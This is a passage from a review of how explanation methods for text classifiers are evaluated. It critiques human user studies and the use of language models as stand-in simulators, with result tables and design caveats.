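| Concept-Shap | 83.3 | 78.3 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0 | 78.3 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3 | 86.7 |

The percentages make the comparison between methods look clearer than it is. Three people judged each text, so each method received 60 answers per dataset. ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by one answer on beer reviews and two on news.

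A more serious problem is that participants predicted the classifier's output for a text while looking at the explanation of that same output. ECO-Concept scores each class by adding up the contributions of its concepts. The explanation showed these contributions, so participants only had to see which class the contributions favoured. The researchers chose texts on which every classifier was between 80 and 90 percent accurate, so someone who always gave the correct label would have matched the classifier at most 90 percent of the time. To reach 98.3 percent, participants must also have predicted most of its mistakes, which they could do by reading the predicted class from the explanation.

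The participants could use the concepts in a different task, where they saw four text examples and had to pick the one that didn't belong to the same concept as the others. With ECO-Concept's concepts, they were right 75 percent of the time on beer reviews and 90 percent on news, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that many of the concepts are coherent, but it doesn't show that people can use them to predict the classifier's output on a text that comes without an explanation.

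The user study of analogies by Ramamurthy and colleagues has a similar problem. Its 41 participants, most of whom had backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics, predicted whether a sentence encoder would rate each of 10 pairs of sentences as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar. For each pair, they received explanations from three of five methods, one at a time. Participants did significantly better with analogies, and with a method that scores pairs of words, than with the other three methods, which included ordinary example-based explanations and a simpler kind of word score. Results for analogies and word-pair scores did not differ significantly.

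Each analogy was shown with the encoder's rating. Because the method selects analogies rated close to the original pair, participants could often answer correctly by copying the analogies' ratings. One participant remarked that all three examples sometimes belonged to the same class. The word-based explanations also included a predicted rating. Ramamurthy and colleagues report evidence that participants used their own judgement as well, and argue that real users would have the same information. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to help users estimate a similarity they can't see. But the study had no group without explanations, and it doesn't show whether participants could predict the encoder's ratings once the explanations were removed.

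### Scores for embedding dimensions remain untested

No published experiment seems to have given people raw scores for embedding dimensions and measured whether they got better at predicting the classifier's output. Researchers usually convert the scores before showing them to anyone. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), for example, combines the scores of all the dimensions of a word's vector into one score for the word.

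The result of such an experiment would depend heavily on its design. If participants saw the 768 scores for the text they were judging, they could use a calculator to add them to the average output and get the classifier's exact output every time. They would do better than the participants in any of the studies above, even if they understood nothing about the classifier.

If participants instead saw scores only for the learning examples, they would probably do no better than with no scores. A person who reads a new review can't tell what value its dimension 212 has, so it doesn't help her to know that this dimension mattered in an earlier review. She would first have to discover what in a review raises or lowers that value, and 20 examples are unlikely to be enough for that. A developer who relies on dimension scores could easily test this prediction by including them as a condition in a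 study like Hase and Bansal's.

People can follow SHAP scores when the features have names. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) showed 34 people a small decision tree that predicted the risk of a disease from fever and cough. The participants, who weren't chosen for knowledge of machine learning, divided credit between the two symptoms for the predicted risk of a patient who had both. The most common answer gave both symptoms the same credit, as SHAP does. This shows that many people find SHAP's way of dividing credit natural in a simple case. But the participants could see the whole model and didn't have to predict anything.

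### Experiments with images

Some questions about concepts have been easier to study with images, because participants can quickly see whether a concept is present, but the results may not carry over to text.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of how many concepts people can handle. Each of the 125 participants looked at 10 photographs and predicted which of four scenes, such as a bedroom, a classifier would choose. One group saw example images for each scene. The other three groups got a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they could see in each photograph, and the software used their marks to calculate a score for each scene.

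| Explanation | Concepts recognised (percent) | Median time per image (seconds) | Correct predictions (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 17.4 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 27.5 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 46.2 | 63.6 |
| Example images | – | 11.6 | 60.0 |

With more concepts, participants took longer and missed a larger share of the concepts in the photograph. Their predictions were hardly better than those of the group shown example images. The biggest difference was 4.8 points, with a standard error of about 7 if the groups were equally large. The researchers had selected only photographs for which marking the concepts correctly would lead to the classifier's choice, so the wrong predictions came from concepts that participants had marked incorrectly.

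When participants could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32 and 6 percent chose 64, even though the researchers told them that explanations with more concepts matched the classifier more often. By comparison, between 42 and 107 named features contributed to an average decision of the detectors for AI-written text described earlier. For text, the software can list the active concepts so that readers don't have to find them, but readers would still have to compare the list with the text to notice a wrong concept.

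*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the original paper on TCAV, tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier. The researchers used captioned pictures, such as a photograph of a cab with the word "cab" at the bottom. They trained some classifiers to rely on the photograph and others on the caption, so they knew the right answer. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and judged which mattered more. They were right 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

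TCAV's concept scores did identify what mattered, but the researchers established this by comparing the scores with the known answer, not by showing them to participants. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the same experiment as if participants had also received TCAV scores and had almost always been right. The original paper reports no such test. The task would have been very easy with TCAV anyway, because its scores directly measure how much the photograph and the caption matter. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against those saliency maps but only indirect evidence that concepts help people.

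*Local vs distributed representations* (Colin and others, 2024) compared how easily people can interpret single neurons and learned features that combine many neurons. Across three experiments with 560 participants, people found the learned features easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers, and these features also contributed more to the network's decisions. This favours sparse autoencoders over single neurons, although Cammarata's work on language models suggests that most neurons are readable too. The two results come from different kinds of networks, and Cammarata's percentages come from audits of neurons, not experiments comparing them with learned features.

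*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used a stricter test, in which people had to predict where in a new image a sparse autoencoder's feature would activate. Features from networks trained without labels were consistently harder to predict than features from networks trained with them. If the same is true for text, it would affect many classifiers built on embeddings, because their encoders are often trained without the final task's labels. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) added a test of whether people can describe what a feature represents. All three studies tested whether people understood single features, not a classifier's decisions.

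### Preferences and measured benefits

Many studies ask people only whether they like an explanation. For example, Moradi and Samwald (2020) report in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* that users found the explanations from their method more understandable than those from other methods. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), participants gave FeatureSHAP, a SHAP-based method, a median rating of 4 out of 5 for both usefulness and faithfulness. But if people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, a high faithfulness rating is better evidence that the explanations seemed plausible than that they were faithful.

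After the prediction test, Novoa-Paradela and colleagues showed all participants eight more reviews, each with the filter's decision and all three explanations. Participants ranked the explanations by how well they helped them understand the decision, with ties allowed. The average rank was 1.6 for frequent terms, 1.7 for GPT-3 and 2.1 for SHAP, where 1 is best. With this many participants, SHAP's worse rank is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet SHAP did no worse than the others in the prediction test, and accuracy clearly fell only in the group shown frequent terms, the favourite explanation. GPT-3's explanations were almost as popular as frequent terms, even though they were generated with no information about the filter except its label for the review.

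The researchers think that participants preferred the frequent terms and GPT-3's explanations because they looked more natural and familiar than SHAP's list of five words. The ranks may therefore reflect how the explanations were presented more than the methods that produced them.

Hase and Bansal had participants rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the classifier "thought what it did". On texts, LIME received the highest average rating, 4.8, but improved the accuracy of participants' predictions by only 1 percentage point. In the counterfactual test, the researchers also checked whether participants predicted better after explanations they had rated highly. For texts, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so there may be no relationship.

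Participants' confidence can also be a misleading measure of whether explanations help. In the study by Sun, Wang and colleagues, Cockatiel's explanations raised participants' accuracy on beer reviews from 80.8 to 96.7 percent, while their average confidence fell from 4.52 to 4.13. Confidence was also slightly lower with ECO-Concept's explanations (4.45) than with none, although the paper concludes that ECO-Concept's explanations increase trust.

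Preferences still matter, because people may ignore an explanation they find hard to read. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues suggest presenting SHAP's results in a more natural form to see whether people like them better. For instance, software could turn the five words into a sentence, which might well improve SHAP's rank but would add no information about the filter.

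## What tests with language models in place of people show

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so each one can compare only a few kinds of explanation. Even the 2,166 answers Hase and Bansal collected left wide margins of error. Some researchers use a language model in place of the participants. This simulator receives the examples and explanations in a prompt and predicts the classifier's output for new texts.

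*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) repeated a user study on counterfactual and causal explanations with language models in place of people, and reproduced most of the original conclusions. This gives the approach some early support, but it is only one study, and the results varied with the choice of model and with details such as the use of memory.

### ConSim

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used simulators to compare concept-based explanations of text classifiers. Each test has three phases:

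1. In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task. It may also get a list of concepts and their importance for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each prediction. Some tests skip this phase.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. These come without explanations, which would give away the answer.

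The classifier gets half of the 40 texts wrong. More than 23,000 such tests with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator cost about $7 and produced over 460,000 predictions.

The four datasets were short biographies sorted by occupation, two collections of film reviews, and tweets sorted by emotion. Two of the five classifiers were DistilBERT, an encoder, and T5, which combines an encoder with a decoder that generates text, both trained on each task. Two more were versions of these models whose embeddings contain no negative numbers, and the fifth was the language model Llama 3 8B. In some tests, Poché and colleagues replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0" to stop the simulator from relying on the names.

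The concepts came from five methods: sparse autoencoders, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), independent component analysis (ICA), PCA and singular value decomposition (SVD). ICA looks for directions whose values vary independently of one another. SVD is closely related to PCA but doesn't subtract the average first. There were also two baselines, one that used the embedding dimensions themselves as concepts and one that gave no explanation.

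To name a concept, the researchers ran frequent words through the encoder one at a time and listed the five that activated the concept most. If a concept could also take negative values, they added the five words with the lowest values. These lists did better than names suggested by a larger language model.

One prompt, for the non-negative T5 and the biographies, listed a concept with the words "dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth" as evidence for the class "dentist". Another concept listed as evidence for "dentist" had the words "patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india". If this is accurate, the classifier treats signs of a connection with India as evidence that someone is a dentist. A reader could hardly guess that from the class names, so it's the kind of information an explanation should provide.

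Scores from different datasets or classifiers aren't comparable, so Poché and colleagues compared two methods only when everything else was the same. They counted how often each method had the higher score, counting a tie as half a win, and ranked the methods by how many others they beat or tied with overall. The table shows the ranks with GPT-4o-mini. NMF needs non-negative embeddings, so it has no rank for three of the classifiers.

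| Classifier | NMF | Sparse autoencoder | ICA | Labelled dimensions | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | – | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| T5 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| DistilBERT, non-negative | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| T5, non-negative | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| All tests | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

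The ranks don't show how large the differences are. A method that predicts one more text correctly than its rival in every test ranks just as far ahead as one that predicts ten more.

Poché and colleagues repeated some of the tests with two larger simulators, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using only the two non-negative classifiers. NMF again came first, and labelled dimensions came third with Flash and second with Pro. (The paper's text places PCA below both baselines in this comparison, but its table shows PCA ahead of no explanation with every simulator.)

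### Embedding dimensions with labels

The fourth-place result in the overall ranking is the closest thing to a published test of scores for embedding dimensions. For each dimension, the simulator was given five words and an importance mark ranging from two minuses to two pluses, rather than a score like "dimension 212: +0.31". For a linear head, that importance comes from the dimension's weight times its value, which is also its SHAP score when the background is zero. The result therefore suggests that such scores can help if the dimensions have fitting labels, but it doesn't show whether they help when dimensions are identified only by number.

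The labelled dimensions ranked below giving no explanation for the ordinary DistilBERT and T5, but first and second for the non-negative versions. This fits the earlier evidence that forbidding negative numbers favours certain axes.

The way the researchers shortened the prompts may also have contributed to the result. They left out every concept that accounted for less than 5 percent of the total importance in every class. If 768 dimensions mattered equally, each would account for about 0.13 percent, and the prompt would show none of them. Labelled dimensions can therefore help in this test only if a few of them dominate. That is more likely when the whole model is trained on the task, as DistilBERT and T5 were, so the result may not carry over to frozen encoders.

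PCA and SVD also replace the encoder's axes with others, and their concepts were labeled in the same way, but overall they ranked below giving no explanation. Changing the axes doesn't by itself make features readable, and neither does adding a list of words if the direction mixes many properties. Poché and colleagues suggest that PCA and SVD do badly because they represent the information about all texts with as few directions as possible. NMF and sparse autoencoders instead describe each text with a few concepts out of many. SVD scored better than more useful methods on several standard measures of concept quality, so those measures are a poor guide to what helps a reader.

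### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Explanations clearly helped GPT-4o-mini only when the class names were hidden. With the real names, Poché and colleagues found no difference between prompts with and without explanations. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using six datasets, new classifiers and four other simulators. They first confirmed the broad order of the methods. Sparse autoencoders, ICA and a variant of NMF ranked above giving no explanation, and PCA and SVD stayed near the bottom.

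The differences were small, however. With real class names, sparse autoencoders led the other sets of concepts, including labelled dimensions, by an average of only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Compared with no explanation, concept explanations generally raised the accuracy of three of the four simulators by one to three points. Most explanations lowered the accuracy of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B.

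The researchers also tested word scores and written reasons. Word scores led to a significant improvement with only one simulator, and written reasons did not lead to one with any simulator. LIME ranked first among ten attribution methods, but it was ahead by at most 0.4 points, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant. The test therefore couldn't distinguish SHAP's word scores from those of LIME or Integrated Gradients.

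The results on IMDB film reviews show most clearly that the simulators were labelling the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output, much as some participants in the chocolate-bar study seem to have done. Without any examples or explanations, every simulator gave the correct label more than 90 percent of the time. But the classifier was wrong on about half of these reviews, and the simulators matched its output only 45 to 53 percent of the time, whatever the prompt contained. Choosing texts that the classifier often gets wrong doesn't stop simulators from labelling the texts themselves, but it does make the problem visible.

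On several other datasets, simulators with no examples or explanations matched the classifier more than 70 percent of the time. Someone who always gave the correct label would score 50 percent, so these simulators must also have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes:

$$0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 0.4 = 0.7.$$

The simulator and the classifier may have misread the same ambiguous texts, or some of the "correct" labels may be wrong. In either case, the simulator can score high without any information about the classifier.

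Even the quality of the concepts made little difference to the simulator's accuracy. For telling dentists from physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder produced a "dentist" concept with words such as "D.D.S.", "dentistry" and "teeth". SVD's main concept for dentists consisted of words such as "scholarship" and "professor", and it counted as evidence against that class. The simulator's average accuracy on the three classes was 71.2 percent with either set of concepts.

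Asking the simulator to imitate another classifier, even when its own answer would differ, generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most on a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The simulator was worse at solving this task on its own, so explanations could improve its score more.

### Explanations that only name the class

Anonymous class names were meant to prevent this shortcut, but they allow another, because an explanation can just reveal the hidden name. Poché and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by using the classes themselves as concepts. The explanation for "Class_0" was then "surgeon", which gives the simulator no information about how the classifier works.

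With anonymous classes, this baseline beat every other set of concepts, scoring 2.2 points higher than the sparse autoencoder and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. With the real class names, it differed from no explanation by only 0.2 points.

Suppose there are three classes and the simulator sees no examples. If it doesn't know what the class numbers mean, it can only guess and will match the classifier about 33 percent of the time. If an explanation reveals the class names and the simulator then labels every text correctly, it will match a classifier with 50 percent accuracy half the time. The score rises by about 17 points even though the explanation contains no information about the classifier.

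This casts doubt on part of ConSim's ranking. A concept labelled "dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth" also reveals which class a number stands for, whether the label belongs to an NMF concept or an embedding dimension. The top methods may have scored well partly because their labels make the classes easy to recognise. Hiding the class names in the labels as well wouldn't solve the problem, because related words such as "teeth" would still reveal the classes.

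Poché and colleagues recommend including this baseline in any test with anonymous classes and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier were wrong about 80 percent of the test texts, a simulator that always gave the correct label would score only 20 percent. They also recommend using difficult or new tasks, repeating the tests often enough to get stable results, and reporting effect sizes separately for each of several simulators.

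They also suggest favouring stronger simulators. The simulators they tested had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest models of late 2026 might behave differently. A stronger model might imitate another classifier better, but it would also be better at solving the task itself.

### Words, sentences and written reasons

Word scores may fail in these tests because single words carry too little information. In their study of questions about a passage, Hong and Roth also turned attribution scores into short statements and compared these with explanations written by the models. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, predicted the models' answers to the second question in each of 1,204 pairs. The table shows by how many percentage points each type of explanation of the first answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

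| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word or short span | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence together with its top words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top evidence rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

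Sentences worked far better than words, and showing the top three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. This supports scoring whole sentences when the texts are long. The simulator already had the passage, so the gain came from singling out sentences within it. Adding the most influential words reduced the gain for all three models, and rewriting the evidence in more fluent language removed most of it.

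Step-by-step reasoning helped most, although much of that benefit came from information about the passage rather than the model. The results were similar when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the simulator for Llama 3.

Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the answers, with and without explanations in the training data, and then had them predict new answers without seeing an explanation. Only step-by-step reasoning helped these models consistently, and the results for attributions agreed poorly with those from GPT-5-mini. Sentences that help a reader who can see them may therefore not help someone who has to learn from earlier examples, as participants do in a forward test.

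### Pairs of phrases and combined explanations

Sun's thesis reports a similar test with small trained models in place of people. The classifiers compared two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it. For each classifier, researchers trained another model of the same type to imitate its predictions, with an explanation added to the input. The explanations highlighted single words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases, with each pair made up of one item from each text.

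Pairs of phrases were the most helpful explanations in 9 of 12 comparisons and raised the F1 score by up to 7.9 points over no explanation. However, the language models standing in for people also received explanations for the test texts. The choice of what to highlight depends on the classifier's prediction, so highlights can hint at the answer, although Sun argues that they add no information because they only repeat parts of the text.

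Pairs of phrases were worse at covering everything the classifier relied on. In 7 of the 12 comparisons, removing the highlighted words changed the classifier's predictions most often when the explanation scored single words. No type of explanation was best on every measure, so Sun calls for methods that combine them.

Two methods in the thesis use highlights to guide a written explanation. The first, G-TEx, made explanations more faithful than ordinary training did, and people rated them slightly higher. The second, CLUE, points to agreeing or conflicting phrases to explain why a fact-checking model is uncertain. The version of CLUE that keeps closely to the highlighted phrases was more faithful, but people found a looser version more helpful.

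These ratings don't show that readers could predict the models better. When Hase and Bansal showed people four kinds of explanation together, the combination had no clear effect on those people's predictions of the model.

### How closely simulators match people

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people and language models much the same test. Both were given a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question and had to predict its answer to a related question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. On average, explanations raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15.

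The accuracy of 28 people rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. With about 700 predictions in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points if the predictions are independent, so the change could easily be due to chance. Yet people's confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. People saw only explanations by GPT-4, while the averages for the simulators cover three models.

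On the questions that people answered, the simulator made the same prediction as they did only about 60 percent of the time, while random guessing would produce agreement half of the time. Participants' comments show how an explanation can mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to conclude that the model would call police officers' work dangerous and to change a correct prediction to a wrong one.

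Other research suggests that simulators estimate the size of an effect poorly. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) repeated an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some language models reproduced the direction of the effects, while others exaggerated or distorted their size.

A developer choosing an explanation method mainly needs to have the methods ranked correctly from best to worst. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) therefore checks whether 14 language models rank explanations as people did in five earlier studies, and how much the agreement varies with the model and the task. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for ConSim, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

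A developer could still use simulators to narrow dozens of methods down to two or three to test with people, as long as the tests include the baseline that only names the class. She might discard a good method this way, since people may use an explanation that a simulator does not use. She might also keep a method whose explanations are too long for people to remember. A simulator has all of a 2,000-token prompt available for every prediction, while Hase and Bansal's participants had trouble remembering what they had learned from 16 examples.
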